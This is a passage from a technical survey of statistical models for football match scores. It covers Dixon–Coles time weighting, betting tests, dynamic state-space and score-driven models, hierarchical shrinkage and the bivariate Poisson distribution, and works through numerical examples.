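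Foulds tested ρ = 0 on 19 Premier League seasons, from 1995/96 to 2013/14, and rejected it with a p-value of 0.006. The departure from independence is therefore probably real, and it persisted well beyond the years in which Dixon and Coles first saw it, but it is small. For a likelihood ratio test, that p-value corresponds to a rise of about 3.8 in the log-likelihood over 7,220 matches, which improves the average log loss per match by 0.0005.

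### Giving recent matches more weight

Where Maher kept each team's strengths fixed for a whole season, Dixon and Coles re-estimated them twice a week, using only earlier matches and letting the older ones count for less. At time t, they maximised

$$L_t = \prod_{k:\, t_k < t}\left\{\tau(x_k, y_k)\,\frac{e^{-\lambda_k}\lambda_k^{x_k}}{x_k!}\cdot\frac{e^{-\mu_k}\mu_k^{y_k}}{y_k!}\right\}^{e^{-\xi(t - t_k)}}$$

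where match k took place at time tₖ and ended xₖ–yₖ. Inside the braces is the probability of that score. The exponent is the weight, which is 1 for a match that has just finished and shrinks with age. A match with a weight of 0.5 has half the influence of a new one. With ξ = 0 all matches count equally and this becomes an ordinary likelihood. Otherwise it is no longer the probability of any set of results, and statisticians call it a pseudo-likelihood.

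Maher's equations, which made each team's expected goals equal to its actual goals, no longer hold exactly because τ contains λ and μ, so a computer has to search for the maximum. With 92 clubs in the four English divisions, there are 185 free parameters (92 attack strengths, 92 defence strengths, γ and ρ, less one for the constraint on the scale). Foulds notes, however, that many of them are nearly orthogonal, so changing one hardly shifts the best value of another. By 2004, a single fit took a few seconds (Altmann, *A Statistical Approach to Sports Betting*).

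The same search can't find ξ. Each match adds a negative term to the weighted log-likelihood, because the logarithm of a probability is negative. A larger ξ shrinks the weights of all past matches, which brings the total closer to zero. The total is therefore highest when ξ is infinite, where every past match has zero weight and the model uses no data. Petretta and colleagues add that each half-week has its own likelihood function and that these functions are not independent, so there is no single likelihood to maximise.

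Dixon and Coles judged ξ by its forecasts. For a trial value, they fitted the model to the matches before each date, calculated the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win for the next ones, and added up

$$S(\xi) = \sum_k \ln p_k(\text{result of match } k)$$

S is the total log loss with its sign reversed. Discarding data can't inflate it, because every match the model forecasts counts in full. Dixon and Coles repeated the procedure for other values of ξ and kept the one with the highest S. The criterion uses match results rather than exact scores, which suits a model built for betting on the 1X2 market.

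Dixon and Coles published a value of ξ = 0.0065. A match's weight halves after ln 2/ξ, or 107, units of time. Foulds gives the unit as half a week, so the half-life is 53 weeks. A match from ten weeks ago has a weight of 0.88, one from a year ago 0.51, and one from three years ago 0.13. The equivalent value for a program that counts days is 0.00186. Using 0.0065 there by mistake would give a half-life of 107 days, and a year-old match would keep 9% of its weight instead of 51%.

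A half-life of a year is long for a method meant to capture recent performance. Suppose a club has scored two goals a match for years, then loses its best forward and scores only one. Ignoring opponents and summer breaks, the weighted average would still be 1.77 after 20 weeks and would take a year to fall to 1.5. A larger ξ would make the average adjust sooner but also react more to a lucky month. The best value balances the two, but the exact choice apparently matters little, since Dixon and Coles found that their estimates changed little over a range of ξ.

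Foulds later found ξ = 0.0041 for the Premier League between 2001/02 and 2011/12, a half-life of 85 weeks. He was studying home advantage rather than forecasting, and his weighting included matches after each date as well as before it. He also chose ξ by a different criterion, the likelihood of matches left out of the fit. The two figures therefore don't contradict each other, and a forecaster would need to check either one before using it for another league.

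### How cup matches link the divisions

Dixon and Coles rated all four divisions together, which can't be done from league matches alone. If every α in the top division is doubled and every β halved, the scoring rates within that division stay the same, so its league results fit both sets of values equally well. But rates against teams from other divisions change, because each combines one changed value with one unchanged value. A top-division team expected to outscore a fourth-division opponent by 1.5 goals to 1.0 under the original values would be expected to do so by 3.0 to 0.5 under the new ones.

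Cup matches settle which version is right, because they pair teams from different divisions. If first-division clubs beat fourth-division clubs heavily, the second version has the higher likelihood. Promotion and relegation also link the divisions, because a promoted club's recent results and its results against new opponents together give information about both divisions. Foulds reports that, as one would expect, the higher divisions had higher estimated attack strengths and lower β.

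These links rest on fewer matches than the comparisons within a division, and using them assumes that a club plays as well in a cup tie as in the league. Petretta and colleagues suggest that a strong team may save its energy against a weak one and score less than its rating implies. If that happens often in the cups, the model will underestimate the gap in strength between divisions. The error would have little effect on a forecast for two established fourth-division sides, whose relative ratings come from league matches, but it would affect forecasts for the next cup tie and for a promoted club's first weeks.

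Pooling the divisions also helps because, as Altmann points out, clubs rarely enter or leave a data set that covers the whole league system. A model of the Premier League alone has no recent information about the three clubs that arrive each August, and the average that defines its scale changes when they join.

### The betting test

Times Higher Education's *Scoring against the bookies* (1995) describes a forerunner of the model, a program that Dixon and Michael Robinson, a postgraduate student, built on three years of results from professional English football. Over 30 weeks, the bets it suggested would have returned 10% if the two had had the money and nerve to place them all. Dixon expected random betting to lose about 25%. He often disagreed with the program's output but said he would follow it anyway because, in his experience, "intuition is random". Shortly before the article appeared,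 the program gave Manchester United a 65% chance of winning the Premier League and Blackburn Rovers 34%, but Blackburn won the league by a point.

The betting rule compares two probabilities. In Dixon's example, a bookmaker offers 9/1 on Preston to beat Blackpool, which corresponds to a 10% chance. If the model makes it 20%, the bet is on. Dixon and Coles required the model's probability p to exceed the bookmaker's probability b by a set ratio. Altmann writes the rule as

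$$\frac{p - b}{b} > c$$

where b is the inverse of the decimal odds, with the overround left in, and c is the chosen threshold. Since 1/b is the odds D, the left-hand side is pD − 1, the expected profit per unit staked if the model is right. A positive threshold leaves some room for the model to be wrong.

In the running example, a bookmaker with a 7% margin would offer odds of 1.90 for the home win, 3.74 for the draw and 3.56 for the away win. Under the independent model, a bet on the draw has an expected return of 0.249 × 3.74 = 0.93, a 7% loss. The correction alone, with ρ = −0.1, raises the expected return to 1.02, a 2% profit. That is still far below a threshold of 0.15, which would require the model to give the home win 60.5%, the draw 30.7% or the away win 32.3%.

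Dixon and Coles simulated this strategy on the 1995/96 odds for a series of thresholds. According to Altmann, it made an overall profit at thresholds above 0.15. They measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the bets, allowing repeats, and recalculates the profit each time. The 90% intervals generally included zero. They also included the average loss from betting at random, so the profit was compatible with a model that had no skill in choosing bets.

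Wide intervals are hard to avoid in a test of one season. Bets at odds of 3.5 with a true expected profit of 10% win 31.4% of the time, and the profit on a one-unit bet has a standard deviation of 1.62 units. After 100 bets, the standard error of the average profit is 16%, which is larger than the expected profit. A 90% interval around a 10% profit excludes zero only after about 700 bets. The four divisions played 2,036 league matches in 1995/96, so a bettor would need to find a qualifying bet in about one match in three. A higher threshold widens the interval further because fewer bets qualify.

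The test deserves some credit because the odds came from the season after the data used to build the model, and Altmann insists that a fair comparison with bookmakers needs a value of ξ chosen on earlier matches. The choice of threshold is weaker. Dixon and Coles found a profit above 0.15 by trying several thresholds on the same season's odds, and a bettor in August 1995 would not have known which one to use.

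A large gap between p and b can also be the model's mistake, because the model uses only scores. If a team's goalkeeper is injured just before a match and the bookmaker lengthens the team's odds, the model's probability does not change, so the bet looks better than it is. Betting on the biggest gaps will therefore pick up some of the bookmaker's mistakes and many of the model's own. The strategy was promising but not proven to be profitable. In *The value of statistical forecasts in the UK association football betting market*, Dixon and Pope later examined odds from 1993 to 1996 and again judged the market inefficient.

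### What the weighting leaves out

Altmann wrote his thesis under Dixon's supervision and used the same method for bookings in football and for scores in American football and basketball. One limit he noted is that the weights apply to everything in the likelihood. Home advantage and ρ probably change very slowly, if at all, so the best estimate of them would use every match on record. The weighting discards much of that information and lets both parameters drift with recent results. The loss is serious for ρ, which takes thousands of matches to estimate. To reduce this problem in his own models, Altmann pulled such parameters towards a value based on all earlier data.

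The formula treats the three months between seasons like any other three months, so a match loses only about 16% of its weight over the summer, even though this is when clubs replace players and managers. Altmann dealt with this by adding extra time between seasons in the model, choosing the amount by forecasting performance, as with ξ.

The forecasts also treat the estimated strengths as exact. A club with three seasons of results and one just promoted from non-league football each get a single α and a single β, and the score matrix does not reflect how much less certain the promoted club's estimates are. Altmann suggested that a betting strategy should ideally account for this uncertainty. It matters most at high thresholds, where a badly estimated strength can make a bet look like good value.

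The model's most serious limitation is that it doesn't describe how a team's strength changes, how fast it can change, or how far it might have moved since the last match. Each fit assumes that a club had the same attack and defence strengths in every match it has played, and gives older matches less weight. The ratings change from week to week only because Dixon and Coles refitted the model. *Dynamic modelling and prediction of English football league matches for betting* modelled these changes for the same 92 clubs by letting attack and defence strengths follow a random process.

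## 1998 to 2019: team strengths that change over time

Instead of discounting old matches, a model can assume that team strengths change over time. Statisticians call this a state-space model, because the strengths are an unobserved state that must be inferred from results. It combines an observation equation, which gives the probability of a score when the strengths are known, with an evolution equation, which describes how far a strength is likely to move between one match and the next. Most of the models below keep Maher's scoring rates in the observation equation.

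A state-space model estimates a distribution for each club's attack strength, rather than the single number a weighted fit produces. The distribution narrows with each result and widens with each week, so its width measures the current uncertainty about the club.

Ridall, Titman and Pettitt point out in *Bayesian state-space models for the modelling and prediction of the results* that when club A beats club B, a weighted fit also changes its rating of club C, because C's old results against A and B now look better or worse. In their own model only the ratings of A and B change, partly because it stores each club's distribution separately. A full calculation would track the links between clubs, so C's rating would still move a little.

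### Change within a match

Dixon and Robinson (1998), in *A Birth Process Model for Association Football Matches*, studied change over the 90 minutes of a single match. A birth process is a count that goes up by one at random moments, and their model has two, one for each team's goals. The chance of a home goal in the next short interval dt is λₓᵧ(t)dt, where the rate depends on the time t and the current score x–y. The away team's rate is μₓᵧ(t). If Pₓᵧ(t) is the probability that the score is x–y at time t, then

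$$\frac{dP_{x,y}}{dt} = \lambda_{x-1,y}P_{x-1,y} + \mu_{x,y-1}P_{x,y-1} - (\lambda_{x,y}+\mu_{x,y})P_{x,y}$$

The first two terms represent matches that reach x–y through a goal, and the last represents matches that leave that score. Solving the equation from 0–0 at kick-off to full time gives the score matrix.

Fitting the model requires the time of every goal as well as the final scores. According to Soccermetrics' review of the paper, *Goal scoring probability over the course of a football match*, the data included more than 4,000 matches and almost 10,400 goal times from three seasons of the four English divisions. Both teams' scoring rates generally rose during a match, with jumps at 45 and 90 minutes because the data assigned all injury-time goals to those minutes. The rates also depended strongly on the current score.

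Dependence on the score, unlike a rise fixed before kick-off, means that a team's total is no longer Poisson. Take the running example, with λ = 1.6 and μ = 1.1, and suppose that a team scores 20% faster whenever it is behind. (The 20% is an illustration, not one of Dixon and Robinson's estimates.) After a home goal the two rates then add up to 2.92 instead of 2.70. Allowing for every possible time of that goal, the probability of a final score of 1–0 is 1.6 × (e^(−2.70) − e^(−2.92))/0.22, or 9.65%. The same method gives the other low scores, in percent:

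| Score | Constant rates | Trailing team 20% faster | Dixon–Coles correction, ρ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 6.72 | 6.72 | 7.90 |
| 1–0 | 10.75 | 9.65 | 9.57 |
| 0–1 | 7.39 | 6.33 | 6.21 |
| 1–1 | 11.83 | 13.00 | 13.01 |

Three of the four probabilities almost match their values under the Dixon–Coles correction. Teams attacking harder when they are losing could therefore explain why 1–0 is rarer and 1–1 more common than independence implies. It can't explain extra goalless draws, because the probability of a goalless draw depends only on the scoring rates before the first goal.

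Dixon and Robinson also tested the cliché that a team is most vulnerable just after it has scored, and found no evidence for it. Soccermetrics contrasts this with work by Bittner and colleagues, who found that scoring makes a team more likely to score again. Heuer and his colleagues did not see that effect in the Bundesliga.

The model's practical use was in spread betting, where a bettor bets that a quantity such as total goals will finish above or below the bookmaker's figure, and wins or loses more the further the result is from that figure. According to Soccermetrics, the model pointed to possible inefficiencies in these prices. Titman, Costain and colleagues (2015) extended the approach to yellow and red cards in *Joint modelling of goals and bookings in association football matches*. They used two seasons of Premier League and Championship matches and tested their forecasts on live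 spread bets.

### Strengths that follow a random walk

Rue and Salvesen (2000) modelled change from one match to the next. In the form that Langseth, in *Beating the bookie*, gives, with the strengths on a logarithmic scale, the evolution equation for attack is

$$\ln\alpha_{i,t} \sim N\big(\ln\alpha_{i,s},\; v\,(t-s)\big)$$

where s is the date of the club's last match and t the date of the next. Defence follows the same rule. This is a random walk. The best guess for a club's strength is its last value, and the variance around that guess grows in proportion to the time that has passed.

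Owen reports in *Dynamic Bayesian forecasting models of football match outcomes* that Rue and Salvesen's best forecasts for English football came from a starting variance of 1/37 and a memory parameter of 100 days. Dividing the first by the second gives a variance v of 1/3,700 per day. The standard deviation of the change is then 4.3% over a week and about 31% on the logarithmic scale over a year. If a team's scoring rate is 1.6, its rate against the same opponent has roughly a two-thirds chance of being between 1.53 and 1.67 a week later, and between 1.17 and 2.19 a year later.

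No simple formula gives the strengths in this model, so Rue and Salvesen used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation method. It draws thousands of complete histories of every club's strengths, more often drawing those that fit both the results and the evolution equation. Each draw gives a score matrix for the next match, and the forecast is the average of these matrices. The forecast therefore includes the uncertainty about the strengths, unlike the Dixon–Coles forecasts.

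They also used their own rule for stakes, setting each one at 1/(2D(1 − p)), where D is the decimal odds and p is the model's probability. This balances expected profit against the variance of that profit. A home win at odds of 1.90 with p = 0.55 gets a stake of 0.58 units, and an away win at 3.56 with p = 0.30 gets 0.20.

Langseth tested a random-walk model of this kind against Maher's fixed strengths, using William Hill's odds for the second halves of two Premier League seasons. With equal stakes, the random walk made a 22.7% profit in 2011/12 and fixed strengths made 17.4%. A year later, the random walk lost 17.1% and fixed strengths lost 23.7%. The random walk did better in both seasons, but the difference between seasons was about seven times the difference between models. With Rue and Salvesen's stakes, fixed strengths did better in the first season, with a profit of 15.6% compared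 with 12.0% for the random walk.

*Dynamic modelling and prediction of English football league matches for betting* (Crowder, Dixon, Ledford and Robinson, 2002) models attack and defence as a two-dimensional random process. Simulating the full model was slow for 92 clubs, so the paper uses an approximation that needs only a tiny fraction of the computation. It applies this to the English leagues from 1992 to 1997, where the forecasts of home wins, draws and away wins compared "very favourably" with those of the Dixon–Coles method.

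Owen's model moves in rounds of matches instead of days:

$$\ln\alpha_{i,t} = \ln\alpha_{i,t-1} + \varepsilon_{i,t}, \qquad \varepsilon_{i,t} \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Owen tried a range of values for σ² on the 2003/04 Scottish Premier League, which had 12 teams and 38 rounds. The forecasts had the best log loss near σ² = 0.004 and the best Brier score near 0.003. Rue and Salvesen's values give 0.002 for a one-week gap and 0.004 for two weeks, so the estimates for the two countries are close. When he estimated σ² together with the other parameters, it was larger early in the season and fell to about 0.001 by the end. Forecasts were better with changing strengths than with fixed ones in 2003/04 and in each of the next two seasons.

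Owen's model picked up Celtic's slump at the end of the 2003/04 season. They scored 98 goals in the first 32 rounds, which won them the title, and then seven in the last six. Owen's estimate of their attack fell much faster than the fixed-strength estimate did. But Celtic had nothing left to play for, and a random walk can't distinguish a drop in effort from a drop in ability. This matters at the start of the next season, when the effort returns. Owen started each season from a fixed-strength fit to the whole of the previous one, so the slump didn't carry over in full.

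### What one 4–0 win does

Suppose the home team in the running example, which has a scoring rate of 1.6, wins 4–0. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that home advantage and the opponent's defence are fixed, and that the home team's scoring rate was also 1.6 in its earlier matches.

With Dixon and Coles's half-life of 53 weeks and 38 matches a year, the weights of all past matches add up to about 56. The club therefore has 56 × 1.6, or about 90, weighted goals behind it, against 90 expected. The new match adds 4 to the first total and 1.6 to the second:

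$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{new}}}{\alpha_{\text{old}}} = \frac{90 + 4}{90 + 1.6} = 1.026$$

The attack strength rises by 2.6%, and the scoring rate in the same fixture goes from 1.60 to 1.64.

In the random walk, the size of the change depends on how uncertain the model was. With Rue and Salvesen's v and a match every week, the variance of ln α before a match settles at about 0.035. Let d be the change in ln α. The most probable value balances the prior, which holds d near zero, against the surprise in the result:

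$$\frac{d}{0.035} = 4 - 1.6\,e^{d}$$

Trying a few values gives d = 0.079, so the attack strength rises by 8.3% and the scoring rate reaches 1.73.

Most of this difference comes from the chosen settings. A half-life of about 16 weeks would make the weighted estimate jump just as far. The methods differ more fundamentally when the club has not played for a while. Over a 13-week summer the random walk's variance grows to 0.058, and the same win then has a much larger effect:

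| Scoring rate after the 4–0 win | One week after the last match | 13 weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting, half-life 53 weeks | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| Random walk | 1.73 | 1.82 |

The influence of the surprise win also declines differently in the two models. Under weighting, it halves after 53 weeks. In the random walk, each later match removes about 5% of the remaining influence, so half is gone after 13 matches.

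### Koopman and Lit

Siem Jan Koopman and Rutger Lit, econometricians in Amsterdam, returned to the full state-space model in *A dynamic bivariate Poisson model for analysing and forecasting match results* (2015). They combined a bivariate Poisson distribution, which Maher had already tried, with an evolution equation of the form

$$\ln\alpha_{i,t+1} = \omega_i + b\,\ln\alpha_{i,t} + \eta_{i,t}$$

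where η is a random shock. If b = 1 and ω = 0, this is a random walk. If b is below 1, the strength drifts back towards a long-run level of its own, so a club that has a wonderful autumn gradually returns to normal. They estimated the model by importance sampling, which approximates the likelihood with weighted simulations. A betting strategy tested on the Premier League seasons 2010/11 and 2011/12 made a statistically significant profit.

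Their next model dropped the random shocks. Koopman and Lit (2017), in *Forecasting Football Match Results in National League Competitions*, made each strength a direct function of past results. The model is "score-driven", but the score here is a statistical term for the slope of the log-likelihood. For independent Poisson goals, the part of the log-likelihood that involves the home team's attack is x ln λ − λ, and ln λ contains ln α, so the slope is simply

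$$\frac{\partial \ln P}{\partial \ln\alpha_i} = x - \lambda$$

the goals scored minus the goals expected. The update is then

$$\ln\alpha_{i,t+1} = \omega_i + b\,\ln\alpha_{i,t} + a\,(x - \lambda)$$

After the 4–0 win, x − λ is 2.4 for the home attack and y − μ is −1.1 for the away attack. The same numbers update the opposing defences, so the away team's β rises by 2.4 steps and the home team's β falls by 1.1 steps. With a step size of a = 0.033, the home attack would rise by 0.079 on the logarithmic scale, as it did in the random walk. But a is fixed, so this simple version, unlike the random walk, doesn't make larger updates when a team's strength is less certain, such as after a summer break or for a club with hardly any history.

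In exchange, it is fast. Fitting the score-driven model took under 10 seconds and the state-space model about an hour. Koopman and Lit trained both on ten seasons of six leagues and forecast the next seven, from 2009/10 to 2015/16, which made almost 15,000 matches. The table gives the average RPS of the bivariate Poisson versions:

| League | Fixed strengths | Time weighting | State-space | Score-driven |
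|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 0.2062 | 0.2014 | 0.1984 | 0.1984 |
| Germany | 0.2165 | 0.2127 | 0.2099 | 0.2089 |
| Spain | 0.1980 | 0.1942 | 0.1928 | 0.1916 |
| Italy | 0.2042 | 0.2025 | 0.2010 | 0.2005 |
| France | 0.2109 | 0.2070 | 0.2066 | 0.2060 |
| Netherlands | 0.1974 | 0.1939 | 0.1938 | 0.1936 |

Time weighting improved on fixed strengths in every league, and letting strengths change over time improved on weighting, though usually by less. Koopman and Lit found that the weighted model was significantly worse than each league's best model in England, Germany, Spain and Italy, but not in France or the Netherlands. Having strengths return to a long-run level made little difference. Removing that return by setting b = 1 changed the English figure from 0.1984 to 0.1987 and gave the best result in Spain.

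Ridall and colleagues found that the score-driven model beat the weighted bivariate Poisson model by only about 0.0003 RPS per match in the Premier League between 2010/11 and 2023/24, a tenth of the gain Koopman and Lit reported for England. The two studies cover different seasons, and Ridall and colleagues included 2020/21, when Covid restrictions kept crowds out and home advantage collapsed. The score-driven model treated home advantage as constant and did particularly badly that season.

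Ridall and colleagues' own model also let home advantage change over time, and it forecast best. It describes each strength by a gamma distribution with parameters p and q. p is a running count of goals, and q is the number a team with α = 1 would be expected to score in the same matches, so the estimated strength is p/q. Before each round, the model multiplies both by a forgetting factor, which leaves the estimate unchanged but increases its variance. After the match, it adds the actual goals to p and the goals expected of a team with α = 1 to q.

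The result is again a discounted average, much like the Dixon–Coles estimate, but the discount follows the football calendar. In the version with independent goals, a match's weight was multiplied by 0.988 each round and by 0.770 over the summer. A match therefore keeps about 49% of its weight after a year, compared with 51% under Dixon and Coles's ξ, but more than a third of the discounting happens between seasons. The best version of the model beat the weighted Dixon–Coles model by a little under 0.001 RPS per match, though none of the ten models compared beat the bookmakers.

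### Hierarchical priors and shrinkage

Koopman and Lit also tried estimating every club's starting strengths as separate parameters. The RPS for England rose to 0.2024, worse than simple time weighting, because each extra parameter brought its own error. A hierarchical prior reduces that error by treating the clubs as members of a population. Baio and Blangiardo (2010), in *Bayesian hierarchical model for the prediction of football results*, applied one to the Italian Serie A of 1991/92. They assumed that

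$$\ln\alpha_i \sim N(m, s^2)$$

with a similar distribution for defence, and estimated the mean m and the variance s² from the results of all the clubs together. If the clubs turn out to be similar, s² is small and the model pulls each estimate strongly towards the average. This pull is called shrinkage.

The gamma distribution makes the shrinkage easy to calculate. Ridall and colleagues start a simple version of their model with p = q = 10 for every club, as if each had already scored ten goals when ten were expected. Suppose a club with an average attack would be expected to score 7 goals in its first five matches. If the club actually scored 14, maximum likelihood gives α = 2, while the shrunken estimate is (10 + 14)/(10 + 7) = 1.41. If it scored none, maximum likelihood gives α = 0, which means the club can never score, while the shrunken estimate is 10/17, or 0.59.

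The pull towards the average weakens as matches accumulate but never disappears. A club that scores 106 goals in a season when an average side would have scored 53 gets α = 116/63 = 1.84, and if it played the same season again, the model's forecast would be about 98 goals. Some of that reduction is sensible, because the top scorers in a league have usually been lucky as well as good. But if the league contains a few very strong clubs and many ordinary ones, a single normal distribution fits it badly, and the model underrates the best teams and overrates the worst, which Baio and Blangiardo called overshrinkage.

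They addressed this with a mixture of three populations, for top, middling and bottom clubs. The model estimates the probability that each club belongs to each group, and shrinks the club's estimate towards the average of its likely group instead of the league average. If the average attack in the top group were 1.5, the prior for the club above would be equivalent to 15 goals when ten were expected, and its estimate would rise from 1.84 to 121/63, or 1.92. The mixture fitted the data better, and they then tested it on Serie A in 2007/08. However, it has more parameters, and the estimate for a club on the border between groups can move noticeably when its likely group changes.

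A model can also rely less on the prior by using more information from each match. Egidi, Pauli and Torelli, in *Are the shots predictive for the football results?*, built a hierarchical model in which some shots are on target and some of those become goals, with attack and defence changing from season to season. After nine Premier League seasons, it correctly made Chelsea favourites for 2016/17 but gave Sunderland, who finished last, only a 13% chance of relegation. In the 2012/13 betting test with equal stakes, Langseth's model with shots lost 6.3%, while the random walk using goals alone lost 17.1%.

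### Promoted teams

The prior matters most for a club with no recent matches in the division. Several clubs in Koopman and Lit's Bundesliga data played there for only one season. Dixon and Coles could rate newcomers from their results in other divisions, but a model of one division has to assume a starting strength for them.

Owen gave the promoted club the prior of the club it replaced. He chose 2003/04 for tuning partly because the Scottish Premier League had the same 12 clubs as the season before. Falkirk had earned promotion, but their stadium was too small. Koopman and Lit considered two other rules. One starts newcomers at zero on the logarithmic scale, halfway between a top team and a poor one. The other keeps the league's average strength unchanged, which in effect gives newcomers the low ratings of the relegated clubs. If a club had been in the division before, their model kept updating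 its strengths while it was away, so they drifted back towards their long-run level before it returned.

Ridall and colleagues used earlier promoted clubs to estimate the starting strengths of newly promoted ones. These were 0.81 for attack (p = 19.3, q = 23.9) and 1.14 for defence (p = 30.0, q = 26.4), so a promoted club was initially expected to score fewer goals and concede more than a team rated 1. They also found that a club's record in the division below did little to predict its performance after promotion, which is a reason not to put much effort into linking the divisions.

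These numbers also determine how fast the estimates change. Suppose a promoted club with a scoring rate of 1.2 wins 4–0. Its attack estimate rises by a factor of (19.3 + 4)/(19.3 + 1.2), or 13.7%. The same result would raise the estimate of an established club with 80 discounted goals by 3.4%. In a weighted fit with no prior, a newcomer's first match would change its estimate even more, because there would be almost nothing to balance the result.

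### Letting the speed of change vary

A random walk with a fixed variance assumes that strengths are as likely to jump in October as in the transfer window. Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and Torelli (2025), in *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction*, dropped that assumption. They split each season in two and gave every half-season its own precision φ, the inverse of the variance, with separate values for attack and defence:

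$$\ln\alpha_{i,t} \sim N\left(\ln\alpha_{i,t-1},\; \frac{1}{\phi_{\text{att},t}}\right)$$

The "weighted" in the title refers to how strongly each period's estimates depend on those from the period before, not to the age of matches. When new results resemble the old ones, φ can be close to 100, and strengths typically change by about 0.1 on the logarithmic scale. When they conflict, φ can fall to 4 or less, allowing typical changes of 0.5 or more. For comparison, Rue and Salvesen's v gives a standard deviation of 0.22 over half a year.

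Macrì-Demartino and his colleagues tested this on the Bundesliga, the Premier League and Spain's La Liga from 2020/21 to 2024/25, with six goal distributions. For the second half of the last season, the new method lowered the independent Poisson version's Brier score in the Bundesliga from 0.683 under Owen's constant variance to 0.677. The score stayed at 0.584 in the Premier League and 0.585 in La Liga. They describe the improvement as consistent, but in the Premier League the new method had the lowest Brier score with only one of the six distributions.

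The largest gains came in the last three rounds in La Liga, where the bivariate Poisson version improved from 0.520 to 0.502. Those rounds included only 30 matches, and over the same rounds in the Bundesliga the new method was best with just one distribution. However, the new method consistently cut computing time, in some cases by a third or more.

All clubs in a league share the same rate of change, φ, in each half-season. If one club changes its manager in November and suddenly improves, the model can allow for this only by letting every other club's ratings change faster too. The paper suggests giving each club its own rate in future, but that would mean estimating many more variances from the same small number of goals.

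## 2003 to 2009: the bivariate Poisson model

In 1982, Maher used a bivariate Poisson distribution to model the correlation between the two teams' goals in a match, which better estimates of λ and μ do not capture. He found a correlation of about 0.2. Most later work builds on the version in *Analysis of Sports Data by Using Bivariate Poisson Models*, published in 2003 by the Greek statisticians Dimitris Karlis and Ioannis Ntzoufras. Their model changes every cell of the score matrix, not just the four that the Dixon–Coles correction changes.

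### Three Poisson variables

Take three independent Poisson variables W1, W2 and W3, with means λ1, λ2 and λ3, and let

$$X = W_1 + W_3, \qquad Y = W_2 + W_3$$

Each team's goals are then a sum of independent Poisson variables and still follow a Poisson distribution, with scoring rates λ = λ1 + λ3 and μ = λ2 + λ3. The two totals share only W3, so their covariance is the variance of W3, which equals its mean:

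$$\operatorname{Cov}(X, Y) = \operatorname{Var}(W_3) = \lambda_3, \qquad \operatorname{Corr}(X, Y) = \frac{\lambda_3}{\sqrt{\lambda\mu}}$$

λ3 is a Poisson mean and can't be negative, so the correlation can't be either. The model therefore can't represent a match in which more goals for one team go with fewer for the other. McHale and Scarf's later paper, *Modelling soccer matches using bivariate discrete distributions with general dependence structure*, allows for this. The correlation also has an upper limit, because λ3 can't exceed the smaller of the two scoring rates.

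For the probability of a score x–y, suppose first that W3 equals k. Then W1 must be x − k and W2 must be y − k. Multiply the three Poisson probabilities, and add up the products for every k that leaves neither team with a negative number:

$$P(X = x,\, Y = y) = e^{-(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3)}\sum_{k=0}^{\min(x,y)}\frac{\lambda_1^{x-k}}{(x-k)!}\cdot\frac{\lambda_2^{y-k}}{(y-k)!}\cdot\frac{\lambda_3^{k}}{k!}$$

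For a 1–1 draw, the sum is λ1λ2 + λ3. The first term covers the case where each team scores a goal of its own and W3 is 0, and the second covers the case where W3 is 1 and adds one goal to each team's score. If either team fails to score, only the k = 0 term remains.

Vakolas (2022), in *Predictive Models for Football Matches*, derives the same formula as the limit of many short trials. In football terms, this means dividing the match into n slices, as for the ordinary Poisson distribution, and letting both teams score in the same slice with probability λ3/n. W3 makes the two totals tend to be high or low together, but it doesn't correspond to anything on the pitch, because real teams can't score at the same moment. It doesn't represent the openness of a match either, because variation in openness would also make each team's goals overdispersed, and W3 leaves them Poisson.

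### Why a shared component makes draws more likely

W3 adds the same number to both teams' goals, so it cancels from the goal difference:

$$X - Y = W_1 - W_2$$

Karlis and Ntzoufras (2003), in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Analysis of Soccer Data using Bivariate Poisson Regression Models*, point out that the goal difference therefore follows the same Skellam distribution as for independent goals, with parameters λ1 and λ2. The correlation still affects the goal difference, because λ1 and λ2 are no longer the full scoring rates, λ and μ. If λ and μ stay fixed, a larger λ3 means a smaller λ1 and λ2. The average goal difference is still λ − μ, but its variance falls from λ + μ to λ + μ − 2λ3, and more of the probability lies near zero. The variance of total goals rises to λ + μ + 2λ3.

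In the running example, λ = 1.6 and μ = 1.1. With λ3 = 0.1, λ1 is 1.5 and λ2 is 1.0, and the probability of a draw is

$$e^{-2.5}\left(1 + 1.5 + \frac{1.5^2}{(2!)^2} + \frac{1.5^3}{(3!)^2} + \dots\right) = 0.0821 \times 3.166 = 0.260$$

compared with 24.9% under independence. The Dixon–Coles correction with ρ = −0.1 raises it further, to 27.3%. The table sets the models side by side, with probabilities in percent:

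| | Independent | Bivariate Poisson, λ3 = 0.1 | Dixon–Coles, ρ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 6.72 | 7.43 | 7.90 |
| 1–0 | 10.75 | 11.14 | 9.57 |
| 0–1 | 7.39 | 7.43 | 6.21 |
| 1–1 | 11.83 | 11.88 | 13.01 |
| 2–0 | 8.60 | 8.36 | 8.60 |
| 0–2 | 4.07 | 3.71 | 4.07 |
| 2–2 | 5.20 | 5.33 | 5.20 |
| 3–3 | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| Home win | 48.96 | 48.79 | 47.78 |
| Draw | 24.89 | 25.98 | 27.26 |
| Away win | 26.15 | 25.22 | 24.97 |
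| Under 2.5 goals | 49.36 | 49.95 | 49.36 |
| Covariance | 0 | 0.100 | 0.012 |

The Dixon–Coles version predicts more draws than the bivariate Poisson version, with about an eighth of the covariance. For the bivariate Poisson version to match its draw probability, λ3 would have to rise to 0.2, making the covariance 17 times that of the Dixon–Coles version. Covariance is therefore a poor guide to how often a model predicts draws. Michels and colleagues consider the small correlation a weakness of the Dixon–Coles model because it is unrealistic for some data.

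The bivariate model also draws its extra draws from different scores than the Dixon–Coles correction does. About two-thirds of the increase comes from 0–0, and the probability of 1–1 barely changes. The probability of 0–0 is e^(−(λ+μ−λ3)), so a λ3 of 0.1 multiplies it by e^0.1, an increase of 10.5%. The bivariate model also makes a 1–0 home win more likely, whereas the Dixon–Coles correction makes it less likely. In the five-league data from 2014 to 2019, 1–0 was rarer than an independent model predicts, which fits the Dixon–Coles correction better.

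In the bivariate model, most of the added draw probability comes from the chance of a win for the away team, the underdog. The probability of an away win falls by 0.93 percentage points and that of a home win by only 0.17, whereas the Dixon–Coles correction lowers each by 1.18.

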